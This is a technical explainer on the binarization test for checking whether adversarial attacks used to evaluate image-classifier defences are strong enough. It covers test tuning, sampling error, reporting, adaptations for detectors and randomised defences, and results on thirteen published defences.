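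The result for AutoPGD is perhaps more useful to someone running the test. AutoPGD missed adversarial examples for at least nine in ten of the images that the model still classified correctly under attack, even though it cut accuracy from 32% to 8% and most readers would accept that it had broken the defence. The fall in its test score was a hint of this that a tester could see without FAB's result.

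This experiment covers only one defence. FAB never failed, so the results do not show how hard the test can be made before it starts to reject good attacks.

### Tuning the test, and who benefits

Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest configuration and easing it until the attack finds an adversarial example for almost every image. In the workshop version, they add that the starting point must be computationally feasible, which in practice limits the number of inner points. An attack that does not get a near-perfect score at any setting has failed. Otherwise, the evaluator compares the score with the R-ASR at the same setting. The attack passes if its score is substantially higher, and a smaller gap is strong evidence that the attack is poor.

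It is reasonable to make the test somewhat easier, because the planted example is artificial and, at an extreme setting, may be much harder to find than the adversarial examples that remain under a real defence. An attack that would break the original model could then fail the test.

But the procedure also lets people adjust the test until their own attack passes, and they usually want their defence to look robust. Almost any attack will reach a high score if the region with label 1 is large enough. After tuning, the score alone is therefore weak evidence, and nearly all the evidence comes from the R-ASR. Zimmermann and colleagues do not say how large the gap between the two must be to count as substantial, so the evaluator has to decide that too.

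Suppose that one attack scores 0.95 when the R-ASR is 0.02, and another reaches 0.95 only after the evaluator has eased the test until the R-ASR is 0.70. Both beat guessing, but the evaluator can compare them better by looking only at the images on which guessing failed. If each attack also succeeded wherever guessing did, the first succeeded on 95% of the remaining images (0.93/0.98) and the second on 83% (0.25/0.30). The evaluator already has the results for each image and can calculate this share directly. This calculation is not part of the published procedure, but it makes it much harder to use an easy test to make a weak attack look strong.

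A better safeguard is to fix the settings before running the attack, so that they don't depend on how well it does. The evaluator could use the published values, or choose values that give a low R-ASR on a separate set of images. The published experiments were closer to this than to the recommended procedure. In the appendix, Zimmermann and colleagues describe adjusting the difficulty until the R-ASR was "not too high", and eleven of the thirteen defences ended up with the same number of inner and planted points. But they chose these values on the same defences they used to judge the test, so it is less certain how well the values suit a new defence.

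Fixed settings will sometimes be too hard for a particular network, so a good attack will fail. That false alarm gives the evaluator some extra work, but a false pass may put a broken defence into use. A failure is easiest to interpret when another attack passes at the same setting, as FAB did, because this shows that the test can be passed. If no attack passes, the evaluator can make the test easier, as long as they report the original failure as well as the later result.

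An evaluator can also choose a range of κ values in advance, rather than a single one, and plot the score and the R-ASR across it, as in the experiment on the Mustafa defence. The plot shows whether the attack passes over most of the range or only where guessing begins to work. The attack has to run once for each value, which can take a lot of compute. Zimmermann and colleagues needed about 2,500 GPU hours for all their results, or roughly 190 per defence, on graphics cards that were already a generation old.

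### The pass mark and sampling error

Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 0.95. This allows an attack to miss at most 25 of 512 images.

A score from 512 images is an estimate of how the attack would do on all such images. If the images are a random sample, the standard error at a score of 0.95 is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.95 \times 0.05}{512}} \approx 0.0096 .$$

The 95% margin is 1.96 times this standard error, or about 1.9 percentage points either way. A measured score of 0.95 is therefore compatible with a true success rate from about 93% to 97%. With 100 images the margin is 4.3 points, and with 2,000 it is about 1 point.

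Zimmermann and colleagues report no error bars because they consider their sample large enough that the overall result would not vary substantially between runs. This is reasonable for scores far from the pass mark of 0.95. Sampling error cannot turn a score of 0.04 into a pass, and an attack that succeeds on all 512 images very probably has a true success rate above 0.99. But scores of 0.94 and 0.96 are statistically hard to tell apart, though only the second passes. An evaluator who wants to be confident that the true rate is above 0.95 needs to measure about 0.97 or use more images.

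Repeated attempts make borderline passes even less trustworthy. An attack with a true success rate of 0.93 should fail, and it has only about a 3% chance of reaching 0.95 on a single random set of 512 images. If the evaluator tries ten different sets and reports the best result, that chance rises to roughly one in four. Changing the settings between attempts can raise it much further, because some changes also make the test easier.

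The margin for the R-ASR, calculated the same way, is about 4 points when the R-ASR is near 0.5. The share of successes among images on which guessing failed is calculated from a smaller sample. With an R-ASR of 0.70, only about 154 of the 512 images remain, and the margin on a share of 83% is 6 points. Skipped images also reduce the sample.

### What to report

Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, warn that mismatched models, unverified implementations and uneven computing budgets can bias assessments of attacks. A binarization test is open to the same problems, and a bare score does not let a reader check for them. A report of the test should give:

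- the number of test images, how the evaluator chose them, and how many they skipped because the readout could not separate the labels;
- the norm and the exact value of epsilon, for both the attack and the planted points;
- the number of inner and planted points, the gap, and whether the planted points are corners;
- the value of κ, with the formula, since the published wording allows opposite readings;
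- the test score with its margin of error, and the pass mark;
- the R-ASR at the same setting, with the number of draws and how many of them were corners;
- the attack's loss, step size, number of steps and restarts, its total queries per image, and anything that differs from the attack on the original model;
- the version of the code for the attack, the defence and the test;
- when the evaluator fixed the settings, and the score and R-ASR at every other setting they tried, including those at which the attack failed.

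## Adapting the test to detectors, ensembles and randomised defences

The construction so far assumes that the defence ends in a linear layer, always gives the same output for the same image, and never rejects an input. Many defences break at least one of these assumptions, and the evaluator then has to change the construction so that an image that counts as a successful attack is still guaranteed to exist.

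### Defences that reject suspicious images

A detector is an extra algorithm that flags images it identifies as adversarial, and the defence rejects any flagged image. Let D(x) be 1 if the detector flags image x and 0 otherwise. The attack must find an image that the classifier mislabels and the detector does not flag. If the detector flags the planted point, the test may have no solution.

In what they call the regular test, Zimmermann and colleagues redraw the planted point until the detector lets it through, and then train the readout. The finished model satisfies

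$$h(x_c) = 0, \qquad h(\hat{b}) = 1, \qquad D(\hat{b}) = 0, \qquad d(x_c, \hat{b}) = \epsilon .$$

The binarization test leaves the detector unchanged, because retraining it could be a hard optimisation problem. This also preserves any obstacle the detector creates for the attack. Some detectors use the classifier's confidence, so they still need the original class scores. In that case, the evaluator can keep the original readout for the detector and use the new one only to decide the label.

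Some attacks on detectors, such as feature matching, change an image until its internal activations resemble those of an ordinary image from another class, which the detector should not flag. The two-class model has no ordinary images of class 1, so Zimmermann and colleagues create reference points for the attack to imitate. These are random points that the detector lets through and the readout learns to label 1. They lie 1.75 times epsilon from the clean image (14/255 when epsilon is 8/255), so they are outside the epsilon-ball and the attack cannot return them as its answer.

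Reference points can still make the test too easy. A linear readout that gives them label 1 may also give label 1 to images between them and the clean image, including some inside the cube. To check for this, the evaluator can move each reference point towards the clean image until it is at distance epsilon, then run the model on it. If many of the resulting images have label 1 and pass the detector, an attack could succeed just by moving its reference point in the same way. An attack that needs no examples can run without reference points.

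The detector's designers tuned it for the original task, so it may rarely flag anything in the new one, and an attack that ignores the detector could then pass the regular test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add an inverted test, in which the attack must find an image that has label 1 and that the detector flags. The evaluator negates the detector's output and repeats the construction, so the planted point now has D(b̂) = 1. An adequate attack must pass both tests, and Zimmermann and colleagues use the lower of the two scores.

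A short calculation shows why an attack that ignores the detector cannot pass both. Suppose it reaches label 1 on a share s of the images, and the detector flags a share q of those results. If s and q are about the same in both tests, then

$$\text{regular score} = s(1-q), \qquad \text{inverted score} = sq, \qquad \text{sum} = s \le 1 .$$

The lower score is therefore at most 0.5, far below the pass mark of 0.95. If the detector flags almost nothing, the attack does well on the regular test and scores close to zero on the inverted one.

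Building the inverted test can take a lot of computation. For each image, the evaluator needs about 20 random draws to find a point to plant if the detector flags 5% of random corners, and about 1,000 if it flags 0.1%. Some detectors may never flag random noise. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that any detector that adds robustness must catch some adversarial examples, and the evaluator can plant one of those instead. The example should not come from the attack under test, because that attack would probably find it again.

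The published pseudocode for these tests contains a sign error. It defines a detector output of 1 as "detected", but its regular test accepts only planted and reference points with an output of 1. The evaluator should instead follow the accompanying text, which requires undetected points. Someone who copied the pseudocode literally would plant a flagged image and then require the attack to find an unflagged one, which might not exist. The inverted test would have the opposite fault, because it calls the same function with the detector negated. The evaluator can catch this mistake by passing the planted point to the code that decides whether an attack has succeeded. If that code does not count the point as a success, the construction is wrong.

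### A detector whose evaluation failed both tests

In 2020, Yang and colleagues proposed ML-LOO, a detector that analyses activations from the classifier's earlier layers. Nobody had independently re-evaluated it when Zimmermann and colleagues tested the attack from its original evaluation. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the attack scored 0.26 on the regular test and 0.63 on the inverted one. They found that the attack targeted only the classifier, not the detector.

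The scores fit that explanation, since they add up to 0.89 and the calculation above predicts a sum below 1. If the calculation's assumptions hold, the attack reached label 1 on about 89% of the images, and the detector flagged about 71% of the results. The attack was therefore fairly good at changing the label, and the detector caused most of its failures on the regular test.

Zimmermann and colleagues then built an attack that pursues both goals at once. It uses PGD to increase the classifier's loss while matching the features of a non-adversarial image as closely as possible. One way to write such an objective is

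$$\max_{x'} \; L(x', y) - \lambda \, \| \phi(x') - \phi(x_r) \|^2 ,$$

where φ gives the activations that the detector examines, x_r is the image to imitate, and λ sets the balance between the two goals. The new attack scored 0.99 on the test. On the original defence, it cut robust accuracy from the reported 99% to below 12%.

### Readouts that are not a single linear layer

As before, the new readout must be of the same type as the original. How to achieve that depends on the defence.

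**Ensembles.** Verma and Swami's error-correcting-code defence combines the outputs of several readouts. For the test, Zimmermann and colleagues replaced these with a trained ensemble of two-class readouts. The evaluator must keep the rule that combines the members' outputs, because the rule itself may hinder the attack. In this defence, it included exponentials and logarithms that ruined the gradients. A test that averaged the outputs instead would lose that obstacle, because an average of linear readouts on the same features is just another linear readout.

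The guarantee depends on the ensemble's combined answer, so the evaluator should apply the usual accuracy check to the final output. If every member labels all the points correctly, a majority vote will too, but the members do not all need to be right.

**Class prototypes.** The defence with a fixed target point for each class, called a prototype, is by Pang and colleagues. Zimmermann and colleagues kept two of the prototypes, one for the inner points and one for the planted point, and retrained the linear layer that maps features to the prototypes' space. If z is the output of that layer and μ₀ and μ₁ are the two prototypes, the difference between the class scores is

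$$\|z - \mu_0\|^2 - \|z - \mu_1\|^2 = 2\, z \cdot (\mu_1 - \mu_0) + \|\mu_0\|^2 - \|\mu_1\|^2 .$$

The squared terms in z cancel, so the boundary between the two classes is flat in feature space, as with an ordinary linear readout. The readout can therefore separate the planted point under the same condition as before.

Keeping the original prototypes also preserves a known difficulty, the gap of about 200 between the top score and the others. If the retrained layer puts the clean image close to its prototype, the gap reappears and the computed gradient of the cross-entropy vanishes. Placing the prototypes close together would hide this problem.

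A k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples and gives a new image the most common label among the k closest examples. Zimmermann and colleagues think the test could be adapted to such a readout but do not describe how. The evaluator could store the features of the inner points with label 0 and those of the planted point with label 1. With k = 1, the planted point is its own nearest neighbour, so the classifier gives it label 1 unless another stored point has identical features.

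With k = 5, the other four neighbours would outvote a single planted point. Adding more random corners may not help. In the pixel example, a planted corner is about 55 epsilon from the clean image in straight-line distance, 63 from a typical inner point and 78 from another random corner, so its closest neighbours would all have label 0. Storing three copies of the planted point's features solves this, because they make up a majority of the five neighbours. This readout has no bias to adjust, so the evaluator has to control the difficulty through the stored points.

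**Generative classifiers.** Some classifiers learn a separate probability model of the images in each class and choose the class under which a given image is most likely. The binarization test trains a new last layer on top of a fixed feature extractor, which these classifiers may not have. Zimmermann and colleagues warn that the test may be harder or impossible to adapt to them.

A weaker test might still work. The evaluator could keep the models for two classes and add a constant to one score, so that the clean image has label 0 and the highest-scoring of many random corners just gets label 1. This leaves both probability models unchanged and guarantees an adversarial example. But if the evaluator chose the best of 1,000 corners, 200 new random corners would include a better one about 17% of the time (200/1,200). Choosing from 20,000 reduces this to 1% but takes about 10 million model runs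 for 512 images. Even then, an attack with a moderately useful gradient should pass easily, so the test would mainly catch attacks that get almost no useful information from the model.

### Defences that use randomness

A randomised defence may add noise to the image, transform it or choose among several networks each time it runs. The defence might then give the planted point label 1 on one run and label 0 on the next, so a single correct answer no longer proves that an adversarial example exists.

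Requiring perfect accuracy in a single run does not solve the problem. If the readout labels each of the 1,001 points correctly 99.9% of the time, independently, it would get them all right in only about 37% of runs. The evaluator would then skip most images, even though the planted point nearly always has label 1. A planted point that has label 1 only half the time could also pass the check by luck.

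The evaluator should run the clean image and the planted point through the defence many times, with fresh randomness each time. If the planted point gets label 1 in all 100 of 100 runs, we can be 95% confident that its true rate of label 1 is at least 97%. The readout also needs to train on several runs of each point, so that it learns how much the features vary between runs.

The usual threshold may be too close to the planted point for a randomised defence. In the pixel example, the planted point scores 3,072 and the threshold is about 3,069. If the defence adds noise to each pixel with a standard deviation of one tenth of epsilon, the score varies with a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the planted point loses its label in about 30% of runs. Lowering κ from 0.999 to 0.994 moves the threshold to about 3,055, and the planted point keeps its label in 99.9% of runs.

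Against a randomised defence, an attack that checks its current image after every step and stops at the first label 1 can succeed by luck. If every image it tries has only a 5% chance of label 1, it will still stop with an apparent success within 100 steps 99.4% of the time. The evaluator should save the image that the attack returns and run the defence on it again with fresh randomness. A reasonable rule is to count a success if more than half of 100 new runs give label 1, provided the planted point meets the same standard. The random attack must follow this rule too, or the R-ASR will be too high. If the defence takes a vote over many runs, the evaluator should use that vote as the defence's answer.

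Judging images on a single run can also make an attack weaker. Liu, Liu and colleagues note in *AutoAttackFix* that AutoAttack decides whether an image is adversarial from one evaluation, so it can keep an image that fooled the model once by luck. They changed it to evaluate candidates 20 times and keep the one that gives the lowest accuracy. This raised the success rate by up to 10 percentage points on defences that clean images with a diffusion model, a type of image generator. An evaluator who makes such a change for the test must also make it for the original evaluation, because otherwise the test score applies to a different attack.

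A randomised defence can also misclassify the clean image by chance. When Zhang and colleagues evaluated a randomised defence in 2024, they attacked every image, including those the model had already misclassified, because the model might classify them correctly on another run. In the binarization test, the attack succeeds too easily if the clean image sometimes gets label 1, so the evaluator should move the threshold or skip the image.

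### Losses that need more than two classes

AutoAttack has a version for randomised defences that averages gradients over 20 runs. It consists of two attacks, one using the cross-entropy loss and the other the DLR loss. The DLR loss needs at least three classes, so only the cross-entropy attack works on a binarized model, which has two.

The standard version of AutoAttack has a similar problem. Its cross-entropy attack and Square Attack need only two classes. FAB and the targeted DLR attack each aim at nine wrong classes in turn, but a binarized model has only one. FAB can run with a single target, but the targeted DLR loss needs at least four logits. AutoAttack's code has been known to crash with an index error when there are too few classes. If a script recorded that crash as a failed attack, the test score would be too low.

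Leaving out the DLR attack means testing a weaker set of attacks than the original evaluation used. Apart from switching to the difference between the two logits, the evaluator can add dummy classes whose logits are constants far below the real ones. One is enough for the ordinary DLR loss, which becomes

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_0 - z_1}{z_0 - c}$$

while the image still has label 0, where c is the constant. If c is low enough, the denominator barely changes across the cube, and the loss behaves like the difference between the two logits. The targeted version needs two dummy classes, and the evaluator should set label 1 as its only target. The constants must stay below both real logits throughout the cube, or an attack could appear to succeed by reaching a dummy class.

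Zimmermann and colleagues ran AutoPGD on two-class versions of the Mustafa defence but did not specify in their paper which loss it used. Anyone reusing their code should check the attack's settings in the case study for the relevant defence, because the loss may have changed from the original.

Even losses that work with two classes lose some of their differences. With ten classes, the gradient of the cross-entropy, as Croce and Hein write it, is

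$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \nabla_x z_i ,$$

which mixes the directions towards all nine wrong classes. The difference-of-logits loss follows only the highest-scoring wrong class. In a binarized model, both gradients are a positive number times the gradient of z₁ − z₀. PGD uses only the sign, so it takes exactly the same steps with either loss, unless rounding turns one of the gradients into zero.

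The choice of loss affects how strong an attack is on the original models. Across 43 models, Croce and Hein found that AutoPGD reduced average robust accuracy to 54.00% with the cross-entropy, 49.46% with the difference of logits and 48.53% with the DLR loss. Vanishing gradients explain part of this gap, and the test can reproduce them if its logits match the original range. But because the test has only two classes, it cannot reveal that an attack aims at the wrong one of nine classes. An evaluator should therefore try several losses on the original model even if the attack passes the test.

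### Writing a new test

Zimmermann and colleagues do not expect one test to cover every defence, and they advise people who propose defences to write their own, depending on what they claim. The same approach works for most of them:

1. **Write down what counts as a successful attack.** This includes the permitted changes, the wrong answer, any detector the image must get past and, for a random defence, how often it must succeed. The original evaluation and the new test should use the same code for this check.
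2. **Keep everything that could obstruct the attack.** This usually means the preprocessing, the feature extractor, the detector, the source of randomness and the rule that combines an ensemble's outputs.
3. **Replace as little as possible.** The replacement should be the smallest part that can create a known adversarial example, and it should use the same mechanism and the same range of scores as the original.
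4. **Prove that the answer exists.** Run the clean image and the planted point through the finished model, and confirm that the first is not a success and the second is. Skip and count any image for which this fails.
5. **Measure the difficulty from both sides.** A random attack with a realistic number of tries shows whether the test is too easy. To see whether it is too hard, run a stronger attack, or start the original one close to the planted point. If the attack fails even from there, it may have no useful gradient, or the region with label 1 may be too small.
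6. **Run the original attack with its original settings.** List every change that the new model made necessary, such as a different loss.

A patch attack might let the attacker replace any 5 by 5 pixel square but nothing else in the image, so this threat model has no epsilon-ball. To test a defence against it, the evaluator could paste a square of random colours at a random position and label that image 1, then make 999 images with other random squares and label them 0 along with the clean image. Some of these squares should be at the same position as the planted one, so that the readout cannot rely on position alone. If a new readout separates the two labels, the planted patch is a valid adversarial example.

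A CIFAR-10 image has 784 possible positions for such a patch. An attack that optimises the colours at a single random position may fail because it never tries the right place, and an evaluator would want to know about that weakness. The random attack should draw both the position and the colours at random, because always using the planted position would mismeasure the difficulty.

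## What the test found in thirteen published defences

Zimmermann and colleagues tried the test on thirteen defences from papers dated 2018 to 2021. Ten have no detector, and eight of those end in an ordinary linear readout. The other two, the error-correcting-code and class-prototype defences, need an adapted readout. The remaining three defences rely on a detector, which the researchers set to flag 5% of clean images.

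Each defence went through the test twice, once with the attack from its original evaluation and once with a stronger attack. The original attack used the designers' code and settings. The stronger one cuts the defence's robust accuracy by at least 12 percentage points. Both attacks targeted two-class models built by the same procedure, so a difference in score should come from the attacks.

Most of the stronger attacks already existed when the study began. Tramèr and colleagues had broken six of the thirteen defences, and AutoAttack had sharply lowered the accuracy of three more. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues had broken a detector in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021), and the oldest defence, from 2018, had also been broken. Only the defences by Sarkar and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues remained unbroken.

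### The results

Eleven of the thirteen original attacks scored below the pass mark of 0.95. Nine of the thirteen stronger attacks reached it.

| Defence | How it works | Original attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buckman and colleagues, 2018 | Encodes each pixel value as a string of bits | Fail | Pass |
| Verma and Swami, 2019 | Combines several outputs through an error-correcting code | Fail | Pass |
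| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | Keeps only the k largest values in each layer | Fail | Pass |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 (prototypes) | Picks the class with the nearest target point | Fail | Pass |
| Sarkar and colleagues, 2021 | Trains the network with guidance from a teacher | Fail (0.04) | Pass (1.0) |
| Roth and colleagues, 2019 | Detector: checks how class scores react to noise | Fail | Pass |
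| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | Detector: analyses activations in earlier layers | Fail (0.26) | Pass (0.99) |
| Mustafa and colleagues, 2019 | Restricts the network's hidden space | Fail | Fail |
| Pang and colleagues, 2020 (mixup) | Blends the input with other images and averages the class scores | Fail | Fail |
| Zhang and Xu, 2020 | Variant of adversarial training (interpolation) | Fail | Fail |
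| Shan and colleagues, 2020 | Detector: plants "honeypot" patterns to trap attacks | Fail | Fail |
| Sen and colleagues, 2020 | Majority vote of networks with different numerical precision | Pass (1.0) | Pass |
| Zhang and Wang, 2019 | Variant of adversarial training (feature scattering) | Pass | Pass |

For detectors, the result is the lower of the regular and inverted scores. Zimmermann and colleagues give scores in the text for only three defences and show the rest in a chart.

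The stronger attack scored higher than the original on twelve of the thirteen defences. The exception was the defence by Sen and colleagues, where the original attack already had a perfect score. This comparison is useful because it does not depend on the choice of pass mark.

For the detector by Roth and colleagues, the original attack failed the test and a better one passed. The detector adds random noise to an image and flags the image if its class scores change too much. Tramèr and colleagues noticed that this makes ordinary attacks easy to detect. PGD produces images that the classifier labels with abnormally high confidence, while attacks that minimize the change to an image leave it so close to the boundary that noise flips its label. Tramèr and colleagues' attack instead matched the class scores of an ordinary image from another class and averaged the gradient over the noise. It always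 fooled the classifier, and the detector, which had a reported detection rate of 71.4%, flagged none of the resulting images.

### A failed test that led to a bug

Sarkar and colleagues had reported a robust accuracy of 60.15%. This was a strong claim, because the best CIFAR-10 model at epsilon = 8/255 in Croce and Hein's 2020 comparison had 59.53% robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

The original evaluation used PGD with 20 steps. This attack scored 0.04 on the binarization test, meaning it found an adversarial example for only about 20 of the 512 images. Zimmermann and colleagues took this as strong evidence that the attack was weak, so they checked the evaluation code and found that the batch-normalisation statistics were not frozen.

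Batch normalisation is a common type of layer that rescales values inside a network. If a is such a value, the layer computes

$$\hat{a} = \gamma \, \frac{a - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + c}} + \beta ,$$

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that value across many images, γ and β are learned numbers, and c is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, the layer takes μ and σ² from the current batch of images and also keeps a running average of them. During testing, it should use the stored averages and leave them alone, so that the network treats an image the same way every time.

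In the evaluation by Sarkar and colleagues, the statistics kept changing during the attack, so the network changed too. A gradient computed on one version of the network may be a poor guide to the next. Also, if the layer takes μ from the current batch and the attack raises a value by the same amount in every image of that batch, μ rises by that amount too and the layer cancels the change.

Unfrozen statistics also undermine the test's guarantee, which requires the feature extractor to return the same features each time. The planted point could lose its label as the statistics drift. Part of the very low score may therefore come from the changing statistics rather than a poor search. Either way, the test showed that the original evaluation was measuring the wrong network.

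Zimmermann and colleagues froze the statistics and increased the number of PGD steps from 20 to 75, and the score rose from 0.04 to 1.0. On the original defence, the corrected attack reduced robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%. They do not report the effect of each change separately, so it is unclear whether 20 steps would have been enough with the statistics frozen.

This case and the detector by Yang and colleagues are the best evidence in the study, because the test flagged each evaluation before anyone had shown that the defence was broken. In both cases, a closer look at the evaluation followed the low score, and then an attack broke the defence.

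### Two flawed evaluations that passed

The test let through the evaluations of two defences that stronger attacks had already broken. The reasons are quite different.

Sen and colleagues' defence takes a majority vote among three networks, two of which store their numbers at very low precision. They reported 13.5% accuracy with an epsilon of 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three networks' class probabilities, attacked the average with 100 steps of PGD, and cut accuracy to 1.5% with a smaller epsilon of 0.031.

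Zimmermann and colleagues found that the original attack worked, but the evaluation passed it the classifier's predicted label instead of the true one. The attack tries to move an image away from the label it is given. The two labels are the same for images that the classifier already gets right. For an image that it gets wrong, the attack moves away from the wrong label and may land on the right one, and the evaluation then counts the image as correctly classified under attack.

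The effect can be large when the reported accuracy is low. Suppose a classifier labels 75% of clean images correctly, and the attack changes the label of every image. True robust accuracy is then zero. But if the attack accidentally corrects half of the 25% that were already misclassified, the reported accuracy will be 12.5%.

The binarization test cannot catch this mistake. Every two-class model labels its clean image correctly, so the predicted and true labels are always identical. Passing the wrong one makes no difference, and the attack got a perfect score. Zimmermann and colleagues compare the test to a software unit test, which checks one component in isolation. The fault here was an integration bug, where a working component receives the wrong input. Counting the images that the original model got wrong before the attack and right afterwards would have revealed the bug. This number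 should be zero, because a correct evaluation counts every initially misclassified image as an error.

**Zhang and Wang.** The test was too easy here. The random attack success rate stayed above 0.75 even when Zimmermann and colleagues used 9,999 inner points instead of the usual 999. They suggest that many more inner points might make the test hard enough to expose the weak evaluation, which is possible, though a tenfold increase was not enough.

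Even a perfect score here would exceed the R-ASR by less than 0.25, so "inconclusive" describes this result more accurately than "pass".

But the R-ASR may not be the whole explanation, because it came from 400 random draws per image. If every image were equally easy, an R-ASR of 0.75 would need only about one draw in 290 to succeed. The R-ASR would then be about 0.29 with 100 draws and 0.07 with 20, so an attack with few steps could not have passed by luck alone. If some images were very easy and others very hard, a few draws would succeed almost as often as 400. The published figure is consistent with either case.

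Another possible cause is that the two-class model removed the original attack's main weakness. Croce and Hein report how well different attacks do on this defence, whose designers claimed 60.6% robust accuracy:

| Attack on the Zhang and Wang defence | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy loss | 64.42% |
| AutoPGD, DLR loss, no chosen target | 48.96% |
| AutoPGD, DLR loss, each wrong class in turn | 37.29% |
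| AutoAttack, all four attacks | 36.64% |

Aiming at each of the nine wrong classes in turn lowers this defence's accuracy by almost 12 points, but lowers it by only one to four points for most CIFAR-10 models in the same comparison. Many of the adversarial examples around this defence therefore seem to lie in directions that an attack finds only if it aims at a particular wrong class. A binarized model has only one wrong class, so a poor choice of target cannot weaken an attack on it.

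This can be only part of the answer, though. The defence by Zhang and Xu shows nearly the same pattern, with 49.40% accuracy against the untargeted attack and 37.54% against the targeted one, but its original attack still failed the test.

### Four attacks that broke a defence and still failed

Eleven of the original evaluations fail the test, but only seven of those eleven defences have a stronger attack that passes it. In their abstract, Zimmermann and colleagues write that stronger attacks that break these defences pass the test. On the project's website, they write more carefully that the re-evaluations perform substantially better.

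In the four remaining cases, the stronger attack scored higher than the original but still below 0.95. Zimmermann and colleagues describe these attacks as suboptimal, meaning good enough to break the defence but not the best possible. An attack can refute a claim of robustness without finding every adversarial example, so it can break a defence and still fail the test. In an appendix, however, they label the same four cases as false negatives or inconclusive results, by which they mean that the test may have wrongly failed a good attack. The evidence for the two readings varies from case to case.

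**Pang and colleagues' mixup defence** blends the input with other images at random and averages the class scores. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it with 50 steps of PGD, following the gradient through the blending, and lowered accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The underlying network had 42.5% without the defence, so the defence added almost nothing. The attack could clearly be stronger. It failed the test, and Tramèr and colleagues had already written that more steps or repeated runs would probably lower accuracy further but would take too much computation.

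**Mustafa and colleagues.** The stronger attack on this defence was one of the four in AutoAttack, but Zimmermann and colleagues do not name it when they discuss the failure. It was probably AutoPGD, because Square Attack leaves 33.91% accuracy, no improvement on the original evaluation, and FAB scored 1.0 in the difficulty experiment on this defence. FAB's score also shows that a better attack existed. If the study had used FAB here, eight flagged defences would presumably have had a passing re-evaluation instead of seven.

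**Zhang and Xu.** The stronger attack again came from AutoAttack, but here it is harder to say whether that attack was suboptimal. The designers reported 68.7% robust accuracy. In Croce and Hein's results, only two of AutoAttack's four parts lower this by 12 points or more: the targeted version of AutoPGD, which leaves 37.54%, and FAB, which leaves 38.99%. All four together leave 36.45%. FAB and AutoPGD search in quite different ways, so their similar results are some evidence that few adversarial examples remain for a better attack to find, although both could miss the same ones.

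If the study used targeted AutoPGD, the attack would have needed a different loss on the two-class model, so the failing score might not reflect the strength of the attack that broke the defence. The test for this defence also planted ten points instead of one, which makes an attack's failure more surprising.

**Shan and colleagues** built a detector on the honeypot idea that inspired the binarization test. They train the network to react to small hidden patterns, hoping that an attacker's search will move towards them. The detector compares each input's activations with those the patterns produce and flags a close match.

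The designers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. Bryniarski and colleagues raised this to 100% with the same epsilon, 0.01, and with the detector set to flag 5% of clean images. Their attack works on the classifier until it gives the image the wrong label, and then works on the detector. It also adjusts each step so that progress against one does not undo progress against the other. Each attack had to produce a randomly chosen wrong label, which is harder than producing just any wrong label.

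The attack already succeeds every time at these settings, so a stronger one could do better only under stricter conditions. For example, with the detector set to flag half of all clean images, this attack still succeeded 93% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues think its imperfect test score hints at a stronger attack that nobody has found yet. It is at least as plausible that the modified defence was harder to attack than the real one, which would make the test result a false alarm.

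The published result gives only the lower of the regular and inverted scores. A low score could therefore mean either that the attack had trouble evading the detector (the regular test) or that it had trouble getting flagged on purpose (the inverted test), which a real attacker never needs to do.

### Weaknesses of the study

The test flagged eleven of the thirteen flawed evaluations, which is a good result, but several features of the design limit how well this result generalizes to other defences.

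Eleven of the thirteen defences had already been broken, so the study mainly shows that the test can detect evaluations already known to be inadequate. Three of the study's four researchers, Tramèr, Brendel and Carlini, had taken part in the earlier work that broke six of the defences, and Carlini had also helped break the honeypot detector. This familiarity probably helped them run the attacks correctly, but it also means that the researchers knew what the result ought to be for all but the Sarkar and Yang defences.

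**The flaws were large.** Every stronger attack lowered robust accuracy by at least 12 points. Most evaluations are off by less. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models, they got a lower accuracy than the original papers in 48 cases, but the difference exceeded 10 points in only 13. For the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network by Mądry and colleagues, accuracy fell by 3 points, from 47.04% to 44.04%. The binarization study included no evaluation with such a small error. The test would probably pass most evaluations with errors this small, because an attack that misses adversarial examples on only 3% of images could easily score above 0.95.

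Zimmermann and colleagues tuned the test's difficulty for each defence, using the same thirteen defences on which they judged the test. They chose the settings by how often random guessing succeeded (the R-ASR), so they did not simply adjust the test until the known bad attacks failed. But they don't give the R-ASR in the text for most defences, so readers can't tell whether a stronger attack failed there because it was still too weak or because the settings were too hard.

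The small number of defences is a bigger limitation than the lack of error bars on individual scores. If the thirteen were a random sample of flawed evaluations, eleven failures would be compatible with a true detection rate from about 55% to 98%. They were not a random sample, so even this wide range understates the uncertainty.

**No defence was known to be robust.** The study did not include a defence that experts believe to be robust along with an evaluation they consider adequate. Such a pair would show whether the test wrongly rejects good evaluations. Nine stronger attacks passed the test, which is reassuring, but most of them passed on defences that offered little or no protection. A robust network responds less to small changes in the image, which may make the planted point harder to separate and find.

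The adversarially trained network by Mądry and colleagues would have been a natural choice. Researchers have attacked it for years, and AutoAttack's estimate of its robust accuracy is only 3 points below the previous estimate. If AutoAttack passed the test on this network at the published settings and a weakened attack failed, we could be much more confident that a failing score indicates a weak attack.

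The closest thing to such a control is the three defences that kept a substantial part of their accuracy under the stronger attacks. Accuracy was 43.9% for the mixup defence and between 36% and 37% for the two variants of adversarial training. The stronger attack failed the test on the mixup defence and on Zhang and Xu's variant, and random guessing succeeded too often on Zhang and Wang's. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, and each has its own possible explanation. But the test's results were hardest to interpret on these partly robust networks, where a designer whose defence really works would most want to know how the test behaves.

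## A full case: the Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence

Most of the thirteen defences in the original study had already been broken before the binarization test was applied to them. Ensemble Everything Everywhere, a defence from August 2024, is a newer case. The test flagged its evaluation, and a stronger attack then removed most of its robustness. That attack turned out to have a serious bug too.

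### How the defence works

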